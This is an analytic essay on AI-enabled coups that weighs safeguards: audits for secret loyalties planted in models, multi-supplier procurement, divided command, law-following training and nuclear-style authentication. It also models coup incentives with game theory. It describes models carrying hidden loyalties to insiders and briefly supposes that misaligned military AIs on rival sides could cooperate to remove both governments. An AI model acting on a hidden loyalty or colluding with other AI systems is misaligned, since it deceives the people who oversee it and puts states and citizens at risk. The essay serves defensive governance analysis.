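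Detection is still possible. Forethought notes that methods for finding secret loyalties should improve too, and that hiding one isn't necessarily easier than finding it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checks on training data and secure development systems with records that insiders can't alter. They also recommend monitoring models in use, since auditors may never be certain whether a model has a secret loyalty. An auditor with an accurate record of who changed what might catch a plot without having AI as good as the plotter's.

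In this kind of plot, the plotters need an edge over the auditors. If they fool the auditors and the army installs the system throughout its forces, the plotters may not need better AI than the army on the day of the coup, because the army's own machines would obey them. A lead of a few months during development could therefore decide a coup years later.

### OpenAI's board crisis of 2023

The best-known power struggle inside an AI company didn't depend on anyone's AI. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. The board had clear legal authority to dismiss him, but five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving.

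Staff, investors and a business partner had reversed the decision. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors, also signed it. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered jobs to Altman and to employees who followed him. Investors also pressed for his return.

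Neither side won because it had a better model. The employees' threat worked because each employee could see that almost everyone else had signed, and because Microsoft's offer made leaving much less risky. This is close to Singh's account of coups, in which a radio broadcast serves the purpose the public letter served here. The staff also had ordinary reasons to want Altman back, including a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion and might have collapsed without him.

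The crisis shows that people without formal control of a company can still stop those who have it. It is weaker evidence that staff would restrain a chief executive, because here they successfully backed one against the board that was supposed to oversee him. It also wasn't a coup against a state, and nobody could have ended it by force.

Automation would weaken the employees' position. Their threat to resign is serious if the company can't develop its next model without them. Companies still need many of these employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. But if AI eventually did most of the research, 700 resignations might hardly slow the company down. A board that dismissed its chief executive would then worry less about the staff and more about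 whether the executive could still give orders to the AI.

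## Whether spreading AI among factions prevents coups

Most proposals for preventing AI-enabled coups would spread AI, or control over it, among more people. Some would reduce one faction's advantage over the others. Others would make resistance more likely or take away the means of carrying out a coup.

### What each proposal would change

Forethought wants AI companies to share their most advanced capabilities with several independent bodies, including auditors, government agencies and legislators from every party. These bodies should get the same access as the head of state and the companies' own executives. Forethought would make AI for strategy and political advice public wherever possible. AI that finds software flaws would go first to the people who protect AI companies and armed forces, and several groups would check that they were repairing the flaws and not exploiting them. AI that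 designs weapons would stay restricted, and more than one government body would oversee it.

Sharing AI among factions narrows a plotter's edge in planning and hacking. It could also make resistance more likely, because a parliamentary committee with good AI might notice a plot in time to warn people. But the committee won't keep up if it can afford to run only ten copies of a model while a chief executive runs 20,000. If a body can't have a capability, Forethought wants it to at least see the records of how others use it.

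On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra proposes a simpler rule that would require a company to offer for sale any model it uses internally. An army that rents the leading company's public model would then no longer be three months behind the company's executives. But the rule only narrows the insiders' lead, and if plotters just need a certain level of capability, it would give them that too. It also conflicts with the delays that companies impose when a model seems dangerous, and lawmakers would have to decide whether a version with safeguards counts as the same model. If it does, executives could keep the version without safeguards to themselves.

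Buying military AI from several developers can stop an insider at any one of them from staging a coup. Suppose each developer has a 5 per cent chance of hiding a secret loyalty in its systems. With a single supplier, the chance that the whole force is corrupt is also 5 per cent. With five equal and independent suppliers, the chance that at least three-fifths of the force is corrupt falls to about 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least one-fifth is corrupt rises to 23 per cent. Using five suppliers is therefore safer unless a fifth of the force is enough for a coup, as it might be if the rest stayed in barracks. Forethought adds that drone makers must not all rely on one company's AI, since that company could corrupt all their drones.

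Adding suppliers does not help against a president who commands all the machines, so Forethought suggests dividing command. One method keeps the existing hierarchy and gives each junior officer a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general can reach a large force only through other people. The other lets large groups of machines act together but requires several people to approve their orders, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful ones. If a plotter needs three of five approvers and has a 20 per cent chance of winning over each, the chance of winning over at least three is about 6 per cent. This assumes that the approvers decide independently, which they may not do if the president appoints all five. The same rule would also stop the army from using its drones against a coup if only two approvers could be reached.

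Cotra and Forethought both want developers to train AI to obey the law. If the training works, a plotter's own AI systems will refuse to help with a coup, whatever AI anyone else has. But officials may disagree about what the law is, and Forethought finds a danger in each of three ways the systems could respond. If they follow the intentions of whoever wrote their rules, that author gains enormous power. If they defer to a court, they would obey it even if the judges claimed the powers of president and parliament, a ruling that a human army would probably ignore. If they judge for themselves, they might accept a loophole that nobody foresaw. Forethought's main advice is to test the systems on a huge number of awkward cases, including absurd ones. The tests should cover a declaration of martial law like South Korea's.

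Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens. Putting down an uprising would then require human soldiers, who might refuse. But the army's drones could fight only the guard's drones. If the guard sent people to take the palace, the army would have to send people too.

| Proposal | Main effect | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
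| Share capabilities with legislatures, courts, auditors and agencies | Narrows an edge and may raise the chance of resistance | They may lack computing power or anyone to act on a warning |
| Sell every model used internally | Narrows an edge | Plotters can buy it too |
| Buy from several developers | Removes a developer insider's means | Leaves the commander's means untouched |
| Divide command | Removes one person's means and adds people who can refuse | Slows the defence as well as the plot |
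| Train AI to obey the law | Removes the means, because the plotter's machines refuse | The law may be unclear on the night |

### Safeguards from nuclear command

Nuclear weapons also put overwhelming force under the control of a few people. Torges takes three safeguards from how nuclear states have dealt with this.

Integrity of command means that forces act only on genuine orders. The machines authenticate each order cryptographically, and engineers harden the systems that carry it, so a hacker who imitates a general's voice can't command the force without the general's key. Containment limits how much of the force anyone can take over through one compromised post or one shared flaw. If 2,500 drones are divided into five equal groups with separate keys and software, someone who breaks into one group controls only 500 drones. Soundness of command means checking the orders themselves, either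 by requiring more than one party to agree before the force acts or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

Commanders have good reason to want integrity and containment, which protect their control against hackers and against AI that pursues its own aims. They often resist soundness because it limits the commanders themselves, and it usually can't be introduced without their agreement.

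The safeguards that armies are most likely to adopt therefore do the least against a self-coup. A president's order to close parliament really does come from the president, so it passes every integrity test. Strong authentication might even help the president, since a worried officer could not stop the machines with an order of his own. Containment would hold back a rebellious colonel who commands one of the five groups, but not a president who commands all of them.

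A commander may accept safeguards that apply to other people. A president who fears the generals has reason to require two of them to approve any large movement of drones. Parliament could refuse to pay for the drones unless the president accepts a similar rule, preferably before anyone knows who will be in office when the drones arrive. Forethought argues that even the most powerful leaders should want such protections if they don't know who will hold power later.

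The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in one respect, because a launch is a rare decision while an army at war issues thousands of orders. Requiring a second approver is therefore a much greater burden for the army. Forethought's version could reduce that burden by requiring more approvers only when the objective changes substantially. One officer could then redirect a drone, but could not send a thousand drones to the capital without others' approval.

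### Checks inside a single national project

All of this becomes harder if a government merges the country's AI developers into one project, because there would be no second developer to buy from. Forethought adds that a project without competitors has less commercial reason to share its best capabilities. It grants that a merger might allow more spending on safety and better protection against theft, but counts the danger of a coup as a reason against merging.

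*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the United States should merge its AI developers, but describes the safety features a merged project would need. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking.) The strongest check in the plan is a board of technical experts, which Congress would give legal power to approve or block major decisions. The project would need the board's consent to train a new model or to give an AI system wider permissions. An internal audit team would examine how managers handle risk, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage.

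Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Staff could also complain through a dissent channel that must resolve each complaint, and a representative would speak for them to keep them anonymous. A division that watches foreign rivals would plan for several crises, including an attempt by insiders to seize power.

For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send news of imminent threats to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An hour's delay could decide the outcome of a coup. But according to a 1979 account, any official could write a message, while only the National Security Agency could send it on. If the AI project copied that design, a plotter at the agency that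 relays messages could hold back the warning.

Most of these features are meant to guard against dangerous AI rather than dangerous leaders. Warnings go to the board, chosen officials in the executive branch, the auditors and the risk team, but if the president is behind the plot, some of those officials may be part of it. Forethought would therefore add oversight by legislative committees and courts, and ideally by allied countries. It would also let several organisations sell access to the project's models, which would preserve some of the outside access that a merger removes.

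### Striking before the balance changes

Giving AI to a new armed rival can provoke the army that the rival is supposed to check, and De Bruin's findings suggest that it could also make civil war more likely. Even an army that doesn't resent the new force might have a reason to attack if it expects to fall behind.

Suppose control of the state is worth 100, a fight would destroy 20 of that, and the loser gets nothing. The army has an even chance of beating the guard today, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 80, or 40, to each side. Next year the guard will receive much better AI, which will reduce the army's chance to 20 per cent and the value of fighting to the army to 16.

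Both sides would gain from a deal that gave the army 45 and the president's side 55. But next year the president could cut the army's share to 16, because by then the army would gain nothing by fighting. This is another commitment problem. The president may sincerely promise not to cut the share, but nobody can enforce the promise, so the army does better to attack now.

The president could try to pay the army in advance. To make waiting worth 40, the army needs 24 now on top of the 16 it expects later. If the president can spare only 10, the army attacks. If the army's chance were to fall only from 50 to 45 per cent, it would expect 36 later and need just 4 now, which the president could afford. Sudduth (2016) notes in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that earlier work reached the same general result that bargaining breaks down when power shifts far and fast.

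Spreading AI can give the strongest faction a reason to fight before it loses its lead. Suppose the guard would win 80 per cent of the time today, and parliament votes to give the army equal AI next year, which would make the odds even. If victory is worth 80 to the guard, the expected value of fighting is 64 now and 40 next year. A law designed to prevent a coup by the guard could therefore lead it to attempt one sooner. Sudan's war over merging its two forces fits this pattern.

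The danger is greatest when a large change is visible well before it happens. A government could reduce the danger by introducing new systems in small steps, or by delivering them to every force on the same day. Same-day delivery is easier with software than with tanks, although a force that trains its people faster would still gain an advantage. A secret delivery leaves rivals no time to strike first, but a false rumour of one might frighten them into striking.

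### When rulers purge

A ruler who fears the army might prefer to dismiss its best officers, but that can also provoke a coup. In Uganda, President Milton Obote tried to undermine the army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971. In Pakistan in 1999, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Within 17 hours, the army had seized the main state buildings across the country and arrested Sharif.

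Sudduth argues that dictators purge when officers are temporarily weak. Officers compare their chance of a successful coup now with their chance after the purge has taken effect. Suppose their chance is 20 per cent today and they expect it to recover to 40 per cent next year. The dictator can dismiss enough of them to halve next year's chance without giving them a reason to strike today, because their chance would still be 20 per cent if they waited. If their chance is 50 per cent today and they expect it to fall to 30 per cent, they attack at once, even if the dictator dismisses nobody.

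To test this, Sudduth recorded purges by 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003, and found them in 320 of 3,200 leader-years. Leaders who have just won a coup should be unusually safe, because everyone has seen how many armed people support them. These leaders faced a lower risk of a successful coup in their first years and were more likely than other leaders to purge in that time. Leaders who had come to power in other ways purged least at the start, when their risk of a coup was highest.

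Leaders who take power in a coup often turn on the people who helped them. Gaafar Nimeiry took power in Sudan in 1969 and later dismissed three of the officers who had helped him. One of them, Major el Atta, attempted a coup and failed because other officers refused to join. If the guard's commander promises an army colonel his own drones and AI in return for support, the colonel should expect to lose them soon after the new government takes power.

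AI could also give rulers a new way to weaken officers temporarily, because an army switching from one supplier's model to another's may be less able to act until the new system works. A president who controls the contracts could choose the date of the switch and purge officers during it. Officers who guessed the plan would want to attempt a coup before the old system was shut down. Sudduth's evidence covers dismissals by dictators, so it can't show how often this would happen, but it suggests that rivals' shares of AI are least secure just after one side has won.

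### Whether guardians threaten the ruler

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove one. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma, and it seems to imply that giving the army excellent AI is dangerous even when the country needs it. In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) think the usual version is wrong. They argue that a serious threat can make a general more loyal, because if he seized power he would have to face the country's enemies himself.

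Their model uses the ratio form of the contest formula with m = 1. Suppose the army is three times as strong as the ruler's own defences, so it would win a coup 75 per cent of the time. Suppose also that a loyal general's position is worth 50, ruling is worth 100, and attempting a coup lowers the general's payoff by 10. Whoever rules afterwards must still survive an outside threat, with the army's help.

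| Strength of the threat (the ruler's defences = 1) | Army's chance of beating it | Value of staying loyal | Value of a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 37.5 | 46.25 |
| 9 | 25% | 12.5 | 8.75 |

The general rebels if the threat is small and stays loyal if it is large. When the ruler knows how large the threat is, the ruler can give the army as much as is safe, and no coup takes place. The dilemma returns when only the general knows, because a general equipped for a large threat rebels if the threat turns out to be small. With these numbers, to keep the general loyal in both cases, the ruler would have to limit the army to about 1.9 times the strength of the ruler's defences, lowering the army's chance against the large threat from 25 to 17 per cent.

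In this model, competence and equipment multiply each other, so better AI for the army would presumably increase both its usefulness and its temptation to rebel. But McMahon and Slantchev say the dilemma weakens as the ruler's estimate of the threat gets closer to the general's. That supports giving civilians their own AI to analyse intelligence. A president or parliamentary committee that could check the army's account of a foreign enemy would make fewer mistakes about how much force it was safe to provide. The model leaves out how officers organise a coup, so it is little help in predicting whether other units would join one.

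In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine (2022) points out that soldiers can also betray a ruler by declining to defend the regime against an uprising or rebellion. Competent armies are especially likely to stand aside, because they often survive a change of regime intact. Only a radical movement that threatens everyone in the regime gives a competent army a strong reason to fight.

Paine's argument concerns threats from outside the regime, but it probably applies to coups as well. Whoever wins a coup will need the unit that runs the country's air defences or its military AI. That unit can expect to keep its budget under either side, so it may wait to see who wins. A palace guard that expects to lose everything if the coup succeeds has far more reason to resist. A government that gives its best AI to its most indispensable force may therefore be giving it to the people least inclined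 to use it against a coup.

Rivals sometimes share armed power peacefully. Meng and Paine's main example in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* is regimes founded by rebels, which usually last a long time. Rebel leaders have to give their commanders real control to win battles, and after victory their long history together makes their promises to one another believable. This is some reason for optimism about dividing AI among armed forces, but only where the commanders already trust one another, because an agreement to give each force equal software can't create the trust that comes from years of fighting on the same side.

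### More rivals, less resistance

Five rivals are a greater obstacle to a plotter than one only if they act against him. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that members of a regime can hold a great deal of power and still fail to check a dictator, because their interests conflict and they can't agree on when or how to challenge him. An army, a police force and an intelligence agency might all have excellent AI and oppose the guard's coup, yet each might prefer the coup to a victory that put one of the others in charge.

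Even rivals who all want to stop a coup may each wait for another to act. Suppose any one of several forces could stop the coup, each would gain 100 if it were stopped, and a force that acts loses 25. If there were only one force, it would act, for a net gain of 75. When there are two or more, each would rather another did it, which game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. If the forces are alike and can't agree in advance on who will act, each acts with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between acting and waiting.

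| Forces able to stop the coup | Chance that each one acts | Chance that at least one acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 94% |
| 5 | 29% | 82% |
| 10 | 14% | 79% |

Adding forces makes resistance less likely here. In the earlier example of five officers, adding officers made it more likely, because each had a fixed chance of acting whatever the others did. Real forces probably fall between these two cases. They know about one another, but they rarely calculate so coolly, and some would act out of duty or fear.

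The table also applies only if one force is enough to stop the coup. If it takes three, each must expect two others to join before it acts, so they face the colonels' coordination problem instead. AI could help them coordinate by letting commanders compare plans within minutes. It would help less with free riding, since a commander who learns that another force is ready to act has even more reason to stay in barracks.

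Assigning responsibility clearly would reduce free riding. If the law names the force that must defend parliament, and its commander faces punishment for failing to do so, the commander can less easily excuse inaction by pointing to the other forces. But a plotter then knows which commander to bribe, arrest or deceive first. A reasonable compromise might be to order a second force to act if the first hasn't moved within an hour.

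### A closer race between developers

Several forces can have equal AI from different suppliers only if several developers stay roughly level. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra warns that this conflicts with keeping AI itself under control, because a tighter race leaves companies less slack for safety work. Such parity would also be difficult to arrange precisely.

A leader that is four months ahead can spend four months testing a model without losing first place. If its nearest competitor is two weeks behind, it can spend only two weeks. Requiring companies to sell their internal models could also reduce the time available for testing by helping competitors catch up. A lead doesn't guarantee that a company will use the time for testing, however, so this objection to required sales is weaker if the leader would have spent its four months getting further ahead.

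Cotra also warns that developers are likely to train military AI in broadly similar ways, so the systems on rival sides might all be severely misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their makers never intended. Cotra's example is American and Chinese military systems that cooperate to remove both governments. Within one country, the army's AI and the guard's AI might do the same, in which case having two systems would protect nobody. This is speculative, but it is another reason to keep some people and some simple equipment in each force. Forethought suggests an off-switch that does not rely on the AI's judgement.

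### Bodies that can detect and refuse

Many of these objections to arming a rival apply much less to helping an unarmed body notice a plot or refuse to go along with it. A parliament can keep a fingerprint of a military model, a short code computed from the model's weights. If the code changes without explanation, someone has altered the model. An auditor can read the records of who asked an AI for what. Forethought also proposes that AI systems alert independent people if anyone asks for help with a coup.

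| Objection | Better AI for another armed force | Means for an unarmed body to detect or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| It provokes existing forces | Strong, since it takes money and standing | Weaker, though officers may resent being watched |
| The side that is losing ground strikes first | Strong, since the odds in a fight change | Weaker, though a plotter may hurry to act before audits begin |
| The new guardian threatens the ruler | Strong | Weak, unless the body can switch off the army |
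| Everyone leaves resistance to others | Applies | Applies, since each auditor may expect another to report |
| It leaves less room for safety work | Applies if developers must stay level | Mostly doesn't apply |

Giving the guard better AI can raise the risk of a successful coup if it provokes the army. Suppose, using invented figures, that the yearly chance of a coup attempt is 4 per cent, the existing guard has a 50 per cent chance of resisting, and the plotters have a 70 per cent chance of winning if it resists. By the formula used earlier, an attempt succeeds 85 per cent of the time, so the yearly risk of a successful coup is 3.4 per cent. Better AI for the guard might cut the plotters' chance of winning a fight to 50 per cent, but if it also provokes the army and raises the chance of an attempt to 5 per cent, the yearly risk rises to 3.75 per cent. Early warnings that raise the guard's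 chance of resisting to 80 per cent, while the chance of an attempt stays at 4 per cent, would lower the yearly risk to about 3 per cent. A surveillance programme that angered the officers could easily cancel that reduction.

Detection does little good if nobody can act on it. A court with excellent AI could find an order unlawful in two minutes, but machines that took commands only from the president would still carry it out. The court's veto therefore has to be built into the command system, so that the machines can't carry out a large domestic operation without the judges' key.

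Whoever holds such a key becomes a target. Plotters could arrest the judges, or persuade them to block the army's response while the guard takes the palace. Splitting the key among several judges in different cities would make that harder, but enough of them would have to be reached, possibly at night, before the key could be used.
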